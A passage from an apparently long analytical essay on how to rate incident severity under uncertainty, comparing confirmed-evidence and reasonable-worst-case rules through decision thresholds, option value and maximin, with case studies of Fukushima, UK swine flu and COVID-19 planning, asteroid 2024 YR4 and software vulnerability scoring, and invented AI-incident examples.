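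People may also ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that people act when they receive a warning. The expected cost of warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL, compared with pL for staying silent. If q is fixed, it cancels out and the threshold stays at C/L, because people who ignore a warning neither bear the cost of the precaution nor get its benefit. But if false alarms reduce q, each one makes later warnings less useful, and C should include that damage, whose size can only be found by measurement.

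### What waiting costs

When harm is growing, waiting for proof lets it get worse. Suppose harm doubles every three days and confirmation takes twelve. The harm doubles four times before confirmation, making it 16 times larger. If each level on the severity scale represents ten times as much harm as the one below, the incident rises one level about every ten days. It is therefore more than one level worse by the time officials can prove how severe it was on the first day.

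The longer confirmation takes, the lower the threshold for acting should be. Suppose the first day's harm and the harm from a false alarm are each one unit, and the response stops all further growth. If the event is growing, acting immediately instead of on day 12 prevents 15 units of harm, so the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. If confirmation takes 24 days, acting immediately prevents 255 units and the threshold falls to 0.4%. Waiting does much less harm if the event is already over, as with a data leak that engineers have closed.

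Mathematicians study a general form of this problem called quickest detection. An observer watches a noisy signal that will change at some unknown moment, and must decide when to raise the alarm. Liang proves that when the penalty for delay increases, the best rule raises the alarm at the same time or earlier. In a numerical example, a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, and the observer raises the alarm once the probability that the signal has changed reaches a threshold. The threshold is 17.35% if the penalty per unit of delay is 0.5, 7.05% if it is 1, 3.03% if it is 2, and 1.09% if it is 5. Making the delay penalty ten times as large therefore cuts the threshold by a factor of about 16, but causes more false alarms.

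In that example, each further unit of delay adds the same penalty. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, solved the problem for a penalty that grows exponentially. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, suggests that such a penalty may better suit losses that themselves grow exponentially. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, lists healthcare, power grids and communication networks as settings where the effects of delay may multiply. Liang finds that an exponential penalty calls for an earlier alarm than a constant one. These models usually assume that the observer knows how the signal behaves before and after the change. Someone rating a new kind of AI failure rarely knows that, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact thresholds.

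Officials can also investigate before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test in between. Investigating first is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. In the invented case of the AI agent that copied customer records, the team estimated a 10% chance that the final total would be at level 4 or above. If the missing logs could at best reduce that to 3%, and the threshold for escalating is 2%, the team should escalate now and read the logs later.

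### Base rates

Even a good warning rule produces mostly false alarms if severe events are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 events, 20 are severe. A worst-case rule flags all 20, along with 380 others that could have been severe but were not. Its false alarm ratio is therefore 95% (380 of 400 alarms).

The costs may still favour this, even though it sounds like a failure. The table below uses the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, and assumes that confirmation comes too late to help with any of the 20 severe events. For the third rule, it also assumes that officials can pick out 100 of the 400 flagged events as the most worrying, and that 18 of the severe events are among them.

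| Illustrative rule | False alarms | Severe events missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for confirmed harm | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Flag every plausible worst case | 380 | 0 | 380 |
| Flag the 100 most worrying events | 82 | 2 | 182 |
| Flag all 1,000 events | 980 | 0 | 980 |

The worst-case rule leads to a much smaller total loss than waiting, but more than twice the loss of a rule that uses some information about likelihood. Its advantage over waiting depends heavily on the losses assumed. If each false alarm counted as a loss of 3 instead of 1, the worst-case rule's total loss would be 1,140, slightly more than the loss from waiting. People who disagree about which rule is better are therefore often disagreeing about how bad a false alarm is, and both sides tend to leave that number out.

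### How much the word "reasonable" decides

The cutoff for a reasonable worst case matters much more for some kinds of harm than for others. One official might use the 95th percentile, which only 5% of such events exceed, while another might use the 99.5th, which only one in 200 exceeds. If the final harm follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the two cutoffs are about 133 and 152, and the choice hardly matters.

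Many kinds of disaster are much less regular, with many small events and a few enormous ones. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a harm x is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible harm and the exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. With an exponent of 1, an event ten times as large is a tenth as likely. The 95th percentile is then 20m and the 99.5th is 200m, ten times as much. On a tenfold scale, the choice of cutoff alone moves the rating by a full level. If the smallest possible leak is 1,000 records, one official plans for 20,000 and the other for 200,000, although they agree about every fact and every probability.

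The gap between the percentiles is only about half a level with an exponent of 2, but two levels with an exponent of 0.5. Past data may not be enough to determine the exponent, because only about one event in 200 exceeds the 99.5th percentile, and a new field with a few dozen comparable incidents may never have had one.

Using expected harm instead does not solve this problem. With an exponent of 1, outcomes between 1,000 and 10,000 records add as much to the average as outcomes between 10,000 and 100,000, and each later tenfold range adds the same amount again. The average is therefore infinite unless something caps the harm, such as the number of records that exist, and officials would have to argue about the cap instead of the percentile.

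### Keeping options open

Harm that nobody can undo gives officials another reason to act early. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. An owner can develop a tract now or leave it wild. Development is permanent, whereas an owner who waits can still develop later, and by then will know what the wild land is worth. The option value of waiting is

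E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the value of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the value of choosing now on averages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wild land will turn out to be worth either 90 or 10, with equal chances, and that developed land will be worth 60. The wild land is worth 50 on average, which is less than the developed land. But an owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 90 and develop it if it turns out to be worth 10, so waiting is worth (90 + 60) / 2 = 75 on average. The option value is the difference between 75 and 60, or 15, so developing now makes sense only if it brings more than 15 in extra benefits in the first period. Fisher points out that option value is never negative and does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

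In an AI incident, doing nothing is often the irreversible choice. If a thief is copying a model's weights, the developer can cut off outside access today and restore it tomorrow, but cannot recall the weights once the thief has them.

The argument instead favours waiting when the response is irreversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when money goes into equipment with only one use. Fisher shows that the 1974 model has the same form as a later model by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in which firms gain by postponing an investment they cannot recover. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, treats the two models' option values as related but distinct. One is the value of learning if the land is preserved, and the other is the net value of preserving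 it when learning is possible. Both forms of the argument favour whichever step officials can reverse, and a worst-case rating may trigger irreversible ones.

Fisher's other condition is that waiting must bring information, since otherwise postponing the decision gains nothing. This supports part of Gomez and colleagues' case for escalating some AI incidents before anyone has confirmed harm. They think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and when no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. In the last case, a developer who waits may learn nothing. But requiring harm to be highly probable looks too strict. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of a few per cent would be enough to justify escalating.

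### When nobody can give a probability

The threshold formula needs a value for p, and sometimes nobody has a sound basis for one. When people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, draws on the philosopher John Rawls to defend the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Rawls thought the rule made sense in the special case where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of choosing between an option that brings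 either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

Gardiner limits the rule to credible threats, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would count. Sunstein points out that people who dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability after all. Officials who choose a "reasonable" worst case likewise use probability to decide which outcomes to exclude, then ignore it among those that remain. An incident with a 50% chance of disaster and one with a 2% chance can therefore get the same severity level.

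Economists have objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when there are no probabilities, because we cannot then infer a person's attitude to risk from their choices. Others, including Milton Friedman, denied that such cases exist, arguing that people's choices can be treated as if they reflected probabilities. Sunstein replies with the example of an urn containing 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A person can bet on the colour of the next ball, but we learn nothing from the bet about what is in the urn.

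He thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. Officials who cannot give an exact probability can often give a range, and that may be enough. If the chance of a severe outcome is between 3% and 30% and the threshold for escalating is 2%, they should escalate without settling the exact figure. If the range is 0.5% to 5%, the choice is hard, and the case for using maximin is stronger.

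Precautions can also do harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each creates some risk. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but allows exceptions. The 2024 essay describes a society that faces many hazards with catastrophic worst cases and unknown odds, and many others that are very bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second. Similarly, a response team that treats every puzzling log entry as a possible catastrophe could miss an ordinary break-in.

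Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what people give up to avoid it. Officials can often estimate both without probabilities. Where the possible loss is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he accepts strong precautions even if some prove unnecessary. He also observes that earlier writers' examples of where maximin should apply, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

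### Cheap responses deserve a lower threshold

The threshold depends on C, so an authority should not use the same one for every response. The figures below are illustrative and apply to each response considered separately.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented if the event is severe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one AI agent for a day | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Take the whole service offline for a day | 5 | 40 | 11% |
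| Withdraw the model permanently | 50 | 50 | 50% |

If the chance of a severe outcome is 10%, the team in the invented case should suspend the agent immediately. Taking the service offline is an almost even choice, and the team should not withdraw the model. Reversible responses, such as the nuclear "Alert", get low thresholds because a false alarm wastes only what the response uses up before someone cancels it.

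If one severity level triggers all three responses, no single threshold suits them all. Officials who assigned the level at a probability of 0.5% would shut down services far too often, and if they waited for 50%, they would leave a dangerous agent running. Much of the dispute over the two rules comes from schemes that tie minor and highly disruptive responses to the same level.

### What each rule rewards

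The calculations so far assume that raters want to get the rating right. Raters often work for the organisation that caused the incident, and each rule gives them a different way to get a lower severity level.

Under a confirmed-evidence rule, investigating can only raise the rating, because any harm that nobody has found counts as zero. In the invented case, the incident stays at level 1 unless someone recovers the missing logs, which would raise it to level 2. A company can respond to this incentive without lying. For example, it can keep logs for a shorter time, give the investigation to a busy team, or avoid asking customers whether they noticed anything.

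A worst-case rule reverses this incentive, since missing logs leave bad outcomes open and an investigation that rules them out lowers the level. But it also encourages arguments about which outcomes are reasonable to consider. A company whose worst plausible outcome has a 1% chance can lower its rating by persuading the regulator that anything below 2% is unreasonable. With a Pareto distribution, the rating can fall by a good part of a level. Such an argument is hard to disprove, even afterwards, because an outcome that did not happen may still have been plausible. An agency that wants a larger budget can just as easily argue for a higher rating. American nuclear regulators limit such arguments by approving the thresholds before any emergency.

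Even an honest organisation will use the wrong threshold if other people bear the harm. Suppose a developer bears the full loss from a false alarm, 1 unit, but only a tenth of the 50 units that everyone together loses from a missed severe event. Its threshold for escalating is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, while the right threshold for society is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. An official who would be blamed for a missed disaster but loses nothing from a false alarm has the opposite bias, and may escalate almost anything.

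## What happened when each rule was used: Fukushima, swine flu, COVID-19 and an asteroid

Japanese regulators rated the Fukushima nuclear accident mainly by confirmed evidence, and took a month to reach the right level. In 2009, British officials' reasonable worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths, but the disease killed 457 people in the UK. Both cases are famous partly because the figures were so far from what happened, so they show how each rule can go wrong but not how often it does.

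### Four ratings in a month

At 15:37 on 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out all AC power at unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Five minutes later the operator, TEPCO, told the government that five of the plant's six units had lost AC power. At 16:45 it reported that the emergency cooling system could no longer get water into units 1 and 2.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued four provisional INES ratings over the following month. The Government of Japan (2011) explained the reasons for each in a report to an IAEA conference that June.

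| Date in 2011 | Provisional level | NISA's grounds | Orders to residents near the plant by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | Emergency cooling had failed at units 1 and 2 | Evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km |
| 12 March | 4 | Unit 1 had released more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in its core | Evacuate within 20 km |
| 18 March | 5 | The release had reached several per cent of the material in the core, and units 2 and 3 had damaged fuel too | Evacuate within 20 km, stay indoors from 20 to 30 km |
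| 12 April | 7 | Two estimates of the total release to the air were both far above the level 7 threshold | The same, with further evacuations announced the day before |

NISA based its rating first on failed safeguards, which can justify at most level 3 on INES, and then on damage inside the plant, which can justify at most level 5. A higher rating required an estimate of how much radioactive material had reached the open air, or evidence that radiation had killed dozens of people. Two of NISA's four ratings, the 3 and the 5, were therefore the highest its evidence allowed.

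NISA's later analysis suggests that falling water levels in unit 1 had exposed the fuel by about 17:00 on the first day, and that the core began to melt soon afterwards. A core melt is level 5 on INES, so the accident had probably reached level 5 on the first night, a week before NISA gave it that rating.

On 14 March, while Japan's rating was still 4, the head of the French nuclear safety authority (ASN) told reporters that "we are at least at level five or even at level 6". The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6* adds that ASN based this on data from Japan. By the next day ASN thought level 6 was "very clear", according to China Daily's *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6* (2011).

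ASN judged how bad the accident already was from incomplete data, without waiting for the release to be measured. It did not apply a worst-case rule. Its estimate was one level too low, but it was closer than the official rating was for the next four weeks. ASN could also give an estimate more easily because it was a foreign regulator with no evacuation to run, so a mistake would have had few consequences.

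### How the release came to level 7

Raters convert a large release to the equivalent amount of iodine-131, counting each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40. The calculation appears in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a statement from the ministry that NISA belonged to. NISA's figures give

130,000 + (6,100 × 40) = 374,000 TBq

which the ministry rounded to 370,000. Caesium made up less than 5% of the activity but about two-thirds of the converted total, so the estimate depended mostly on the substance that had escaped in the smaller amount.

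A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, made its own estimate by working backwards from radiation measurements outside the plant, whereas NISA had relied on an analysis of conditions inside the reactors. NISA later revised its figures with better plant data, and the last column for that revision is calculated with the same arithmetic.

| Estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Total in iodine equivalent (TBq) |
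|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, 12 April | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission, 12 April | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 |
| NISA, revised by June | 160,000 | 15,000 | 760,000 |
| Chernobyl, for comparison | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA's estimate doubled within two months, but the level stayed the same. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the suggested threshold of about 50,000 TBq, so NISA could have overestimated the release by a factor of seven and still have given the right rating.

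Level 7 is the top of the scale, so the rating put Fukushima alongside Chernobyl. The ministry said twice in its short statement that Fukushima had released only about 10% as much radioactive material. That was a fair summary of estimates that ranged from 7% to 12%, and the public needed to hear it because they could not tell the two releases apart from the level alone.

### Why level 7 took until April

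Most of the radioactive material had escaped long before 12 April. The commission's estimate covers the period to 5 April, and the Government of Japan put the release rate after early April at no more than one TBq an hour. At that rate, less than 200 TBq escaped between 5 and 12 April. So the accident must have passed the level 7 threshold at least a week before the rating, and probably weeks before, since the explosions and the venting of the reactors happened in the first days.

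Some of the delay came from the way NISA had divided up the accident. It had given units 1, 2 and 3 separate level 5 ratings, and IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) notes that the new rating treated them as a single event. Rating the units separately may have made the accident look smaller, but it can't explain why none of them was rated above level 5. If the three reactors together released 370,000 TBq, at least one of them released more than 120,000 TBq, which is over twice the threshold for level 7.

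Missing data explains more. Most of the radiation monitoring posts around the plant stopped working at the start of the accident. Japan had one computer system to forecast how a reactor accident would develop and another to forecast where the radiation would go. Neither could serve its main purpose, because the first lacked readings from the plant and the second lacked an estimate of the release. The science ministry did not take over coordinating the monitoring until 16 March.

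The criteria made this gap matter more than it had to. Under a rule that allowed NISA to rate a probable release, three reactors with damaged fuel and a series of explosions would have been strong grounds for a 6 or a 7 in mid-March. INES required a figure for the release, but a rough one would have been enough, because the manual accepts rough estimates for provisional ratings and the release turned out to be far above the boundary. ASN had come within one level of the final rating on day four. The rules and the broken instruments probably explain about the first week of the delay, but much less of the rest. The Government of Japan conceded that NISA should have revised the rating "more promptly and appropriately".

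A worst-case rule would have done better at Fukushima Daiichi, where level 7 was plausible on the first evening because three reactors were losing their cooling. The tsunami also damaged the systems that remove heat from three of the four reactors at a second plant, Fukushima Daini, about 12 km down the coast. The government declared an emergency there too, at 07:45 on 12 March, and ordered people within 10 km to leave by that evening. Daini still had one outside power line, and its staff laid temporary cables and had all four reactors safely cold by the morning of 15 March. A regulator who rated by the worst plausible outcome would probably have put both plants near the top of the scale on 12 March, which would have been right for Daiichi but too high for Daini.

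### Whether the late rating delayed protection

Japan used both rules at once, basing the public rating on confirmed evidence and the evacuations on a reasonable worst case. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03 on 11 March and ordered the first evacuation at 21:23, when the official INES level was 3. At 18:25 on 12 March, he ordered people within 20 km to leave. According to the Government of Japan, he set these zones by judging whether radioactive material might escape.

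The delays in protecting people arose elsewhere. More than two hours passed between TEPCO's report of a nuclear emergency and the prime minister's declaration, and another two before the first evacuation order. People between 20 and 30 km from the plant were told on 15 March to stay indoors, and then found it increasingly hard to get food and fuel. Many left without being asked.

The people who waited longest lived further out, in places such as Iitate village, where monitoring later found heavy contamination. The government announced on 11 April that it would evacuate these areas because residents could receive more than 20 mSv over the following year, but it didn't issue the instruction until 22 April. The announcement came a day before the level 7 rating, probably because both decisions depended on measurements that Japan had been slow to collect, rather than because one led to the other.

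A level 6 or 7 rating in March might have persuaded more people in those villages to leave on their own, or put more pressure on ministers to consider areas beyond the 30 km line. Nobody can tell from a single accident whether it would have. But the dates rule out the simpler charge that officials left people near the plant in danger because the INES rating was low.

### Criticism of INES after Fukushima

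Most complaints about INES concerned communication. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told the June 2011 conference that the scale had been ineffective as a communication tool during the accident, and asked its advisory committee to look for improvements (IAEA, *A Safer System for Nuclear Power Operation*). His deputy for nuclear safety, Denis Flory, was still making the same point a year later (Dalton, 2012, *INES ‘Did Not Play Its Part’ In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*).

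The IAEA responded by adding guidance without changing the levels. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) includes an annex on accidents that are still developing. It also says that countries rate events on INES "retrospectively", while emergency workers act in advance to protect people. This is a reasonable defence against the criticism that INES failed to guide the response, since it was never meant to do so. It is less convincing as a defence against the criticism that INES misinformed the public, because the IAEA's own log describes the scale as a way to inform the public "promptly", which is hard to do with a retrospective rating while an accident is still going on.

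In April 2018, officials from 51 countries reviewed a draft of a new manual that took Fukushima into account and added a chapter on public communication (IAEA, 2018). In its directive on the subject, the American NRC tells staff to follow the 2008 edition, the one Japan was using.

Other critics thought the levels themselves were flawed. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents and estimated the dollar cost of each, counting property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for every death. They found INES scores for only 72 of the accidents. Among those, each step up the scale went with about 2.7 times as much damage, rather than ten times. Fukushima was so expensive that it would have needed a level of 10.6 to fit the pattern. Accidents at levels 3 and 4 did not differ reliably in cost.

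INES is not meant to measure cost, as the three researchers acknowledge, and the cost of an accident depends on who lives nearby and how much land the government decides to clean. Their comparison of INES levels with radiation releases is more damaging to the scale. There too, they found that INES rated the largest releases too low and that some level 3 events should have been level 2.

They prefer an open-ended scale, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which works like the Richter scale for earthquakes:

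M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the release in terabecquerels. With the ministry's April figures in iodine equivalent, Fukushima comes out at about 6.9 and Chernobyl at 8.0, so the difference that the ministry had to explain in words would have been visible in the number. NISA's later doubling of its estimate would have added 0.3.

It is hard to decide what the formula should count as a release. Wheatley and colleagues list Three Mile Island with Chernobyl among the four largest, although nobody outside the American plant could have received more than a trivial dose. Their figure probably includes noble gases, which INES counts as zero because they do so little harm. The open-ended scale would not have helped in March 2011, because it needs a value for R and NISA did not have one.

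The same study found that the cost of nuclear accidents since 1980 has followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.55, and that Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. Because the tail is so heavy, two officials who set the "reasonable" worst case at the 95th and 99.5th percentiles would give ratings almost two levels apart.

### Swine flu

The UK went into the 2009 influenza pandemic with a planning figure of 750,000 deaths. This was the national framework's worst case for any flu pandemic, and officials did not expect this one to cause that many. After the new virus arrived, the worst case being cited was 65,000 deaths. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* says the pandemic "fell miles short" of such figures.

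A timeline in StrategicRisk lists 283 deaths by 10 December 2009, 411 by 4 February 2010 and 457 by 18 March. The worst case was about 140 times the March total, or a little over two levels higher on a scale where each level is ten times the one below.

The larger planning figure assumed that half the population, or about 30 million people, would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die. Williams (2010) puts the actual number of people who fell ill at 800,000, and the 457 deaths were 0.06% of that number. Both assumptions were about 40 times too high for this virus, so multiplying them gave a number of deaths about 1,600 times too high. The case count is uncertain because many people with mild flu never see a doctor. If more people were ill than the count suggests, the planners were closer on how far the disease would spread and even further off on how deadly it would be.

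The same problem makes early estimates of a new disease's death rate too high. Hospitals notice the severe cases first. If ten of 1,000 known patients have died, the disease seems to kill 1% of the people who catch it, but if another 49,000 people have had it without anyone noticing, the true figure is 0.02%. Straight Statistics argues that nobody could estimate the death rate sensibly without blood tests to show how many people had been infected. An official who sets a worst case before those tests exist has to allow for a death rate that later data will probably rule out.

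Deaths are also a slightly misleading measure of this pandemic, because it killed younger people than flu usually does. Measured in years of life lost, Straight Statistics puts it somewhere between a normal flu year and the 1968 pandemic. The gap is smaller on this measure but still large.

Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response for the government and still judged it "proportionate and effective". It had cost £1.2 billion, including about £655 million for preparations such as vaccine contracts and stocks of antiviral drugs and masks.

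The fair way to judge whether the £1.2 billion response was "proportionate" is by what officials could have known when they spent the money, rather than by the eventual toll of 457 deaths. Suppose the response would have halved the 65,000 deaths in the worst case, saving 32,500 lives. If the worst case had a 10% chance of happening, the expected saving was 3,250 lives, at about £370,000 each. If it had a 1% chance, the expected saving was 325 lives, at about £3.7 million each. By the usual standards of public spending, the response would be a bargain at 10% but hard to defend at 1%. The worst-case figure came without a probability, so it does not help anyone decide which of these calculations to use.

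Hine (2010), in *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, declined to say which worst case future planning should use. She recommended that the government's chief scientific adviser convene a working group on how officials calculate planning scenarios. She also pointed out that ministers would have to decide whether to pay for the capacity to cope with 750,000 deaths. A government can publish a worst case without funding a response to it, which frightens people and leaves them no better protected.

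According to the UK government's *Publication of independent review into the response to the 2009 swine flu* (2011), her 28 recommendations were also meant to make future responses more proportionate and improve how the government handles scientific advice and talks to the public.

None of this shows that 65,000 was unreasonable in the summer of 2009. A worst case with a 1% chance should fail to happen 99 times in 100, so we can't tell from one mild pandemic whether officials judged the odds well or badly.

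### COVID-19 and planning for a single scenario

Officials kept the figure of 750,000 after the review of swine flu, and documents released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) show how they arrived at it. In guidance among those documents, planners assume that up to 4% of people who fall ill need hospital care and that a quarter of those need intensive care. With 30 million people ill, that would mean up to 1.2 million hospital patients over the pandemic, including up to 300,000 in intensive care.

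The guidance says that combining the figures is potentially misleading, because a pandemic is unlikely to have both a very high rate of illness and a very high death rate, but it still recommends the combined figure for national planning. For example, if each rate had a one in 20 chance of being that high, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in 400. Officials who build a worst case by choosing a pessimistic value for every input can end up with a scenario much less likely than they intended.

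A reasonable worst case may also not be bad enough. According to the same evidence, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), pandemics "significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case" are possible. There was no known link between how easily a flu virus spreads and how severe it is, so a virus could be extreme in both respects.

COVID-19, caused by a different virus, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, well below the planning figure of 750,000. That figure left out the effect of any response, while the actual toll reflects lockdowns and a vaccination campaign. Nobody knows how many people would have died without these measures, so comparing the two numbers cannot show whether the flu scenario was too high or too low. A country can have fewer deaths than its worst case and still face an emergency quite unlike the one in its plan.

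Fukushima is a clearer example of an event exceeding the assumed worst case, because wave height is simple to measure. The plant's licence assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres. A reassessment in 2002 increased the maximum to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised a seawater pump at one unit in response. The wave in 2011 was 14 to 15 metres high, about two and a half times the revised maximum.

British officials had practical reasons for relying on one scenario per risk. Under the internal guidance for the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public register, they are supposed to choose a "challenging yet plausible" scenario. The stated aim, in the version published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, is to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. Officials also tried to leave out scenarios whose consequences closely resembled those of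 a more likely risk. A scenario generally needed at least a one in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, unless it was an attack that someone had the intent and ability to carry out.

A single scenario makes risks easier to rank, but it is a poor basis for preparing for any one of them. In January 2021, during the pandemic, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The Academy's report, *Building resilience*, recommends planning for a range of scenarios, because different versions of a risk require different capabilities and cause different chains of consequences. One of the models it cites is the operator of Britain's electricity grid, which publishes four pathways for energy supply and demand up to 2050 and looks for investments that make sense across them.

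The academy also wants planners to concentrate on impact, "with less focus on likelihood". This is good advice for a health service deciding how many kinds of emergency to prepare for, since the probabilities are often little better than guesses. But it is a risky rule for spending. The swine flu response could have been good value or a waste of money depending on whether the worst case had a 10% or a 1% chance of happening, and planners could not have worked out which by studying its impact in more detail.

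The academy reports that the government adopted many of its recommendations for the 2021/22 assessment. The method that the Cabinet Office published in 2023 allows several scenarios for some risks, and it covers a longer period for accidents and natural hazards than the two years in the older guidance. However, the reasonable worst case remains the standard scenario, and the public register still gives each scenario a single impact score.

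### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile recorded asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 50 metres across, large enough to seriously damage a city. Astronomers rated it 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do.

This rating reflected only potential harm, since nothing had happened and probably nothing would. The chance of an impact rose for several weeks. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives a peak of 2.8% on 18 February 2025, while the IAWN (2025), the international network that issues asteroid warnings, gives 3.1%. The next day, observations from a large telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* reported that by 20 February NASA's estimate was 0.28%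 and the rating had dropped to 1. By 24 February the chance was 0.004%, or about one in 26,000, and the rating was 0.

Good measurements normally make the estimated chance of an asteroid impact rise and then suddenly collapse, even when nobody has made a mistake. If, on the day of the possible impact, the asteroid could be anywhere on a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth is somewhere on that strip, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shrink the strip to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When further observations shrink the strip to a part that leaves the Earth out, the chance falls to almost nothing. If the 3% estimate was right, this will happen with about 97 in every 100 such asteroids, and the other three will hit.

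Astronomers had agreed on public thresholds in advance. The IAWN issues a notification when the chance of an impact reaches 1%, and another when it falls back below 1%. Richard Binzel, who developed the Torino scale, explained in Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that an object of this size drops to level 0 once the chance is below one in 1,000. NASA's and ESA's estimates of the peak chance differed slightly, but both were well inside the same band, so the public saw one level.

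Astronomers could lower the rating without admitting an error, because it described only what they knew at the time. They had also published the probability beside the level, so anyone alarmed by a "3" could see that the asteroid had a 97% chance of missing. People who heard that swine flu could kill 65,000 were given no probability.

The asteroid case was easy in other ways. The impact was almost eight years off, the main response was to keep observing it, and nobody had an interest in making the asteroid seem more or less dangerous than it was. Above all, astronomers could get better data by waiting for a dark sky, whereas at Fukushima the instruments had failed when the regulator needed them and the release continued while officials waited.

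## How often worst-case ratings come true, and what false alarms do

Software security shows how often each rule goes wrong, because security teams apply both to tens of thousands of flaws a year. People who find a flaw in a program usually publish it under a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Scorers then rate it by the damage an attacker could do with it, and CISA, the US cyber security agency, separately lists the flaws that attackers have used.

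### Two ratings for the same flaw

Most scorers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Scores run from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is "high" and 9 or more is "critical". According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score, the part most people quote, "assumes the reasonable worst-case impact" across the different places where people run the software.

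In its guidance for version 3.1, FIRST also told scorers to assume that the software is set up in whatever way the attack requires, as long as that set-up is reasonable. A set-up is not reasonable if someone has deliberately disabled the security features, or if the vendor says nobody should ever use it.

NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, scores a flaw using a "worst case scenario approach" when the vendor announces it but withholds the details. A flaw published with no details gets a 10. A vendor that wants a lower score therefore has to explain the flaw.

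The base score stays the same over time, even if nobody ever attacks the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* presents the vendor's score as a starting point for customers to refine with what they know about current attacks and their own networks. The guide calls the value of this step "often overlooked".

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, by contrast, relies on confirmed attacks. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive to federal agencies, created the catalog and required agencies to fix every flaw on it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. A failed attempt counts as use, even against a decoy computer that defenders set up as a trap. Scanning for the flaw or publishing code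 that would exploit it does not count. A flaw can therefore qualify even if no attack using it has caused harm.

A flaw's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the flaw is safe. runZero's *KEVology* explains that CISA also wants a flaw to matter to the federal government before listing it. The flaw exploited by the well-known malware BlackLotus stayed off the list because it had no simple remedy, although the National Security Agency had published a guide to limiting the damage.

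### How many high scores come true

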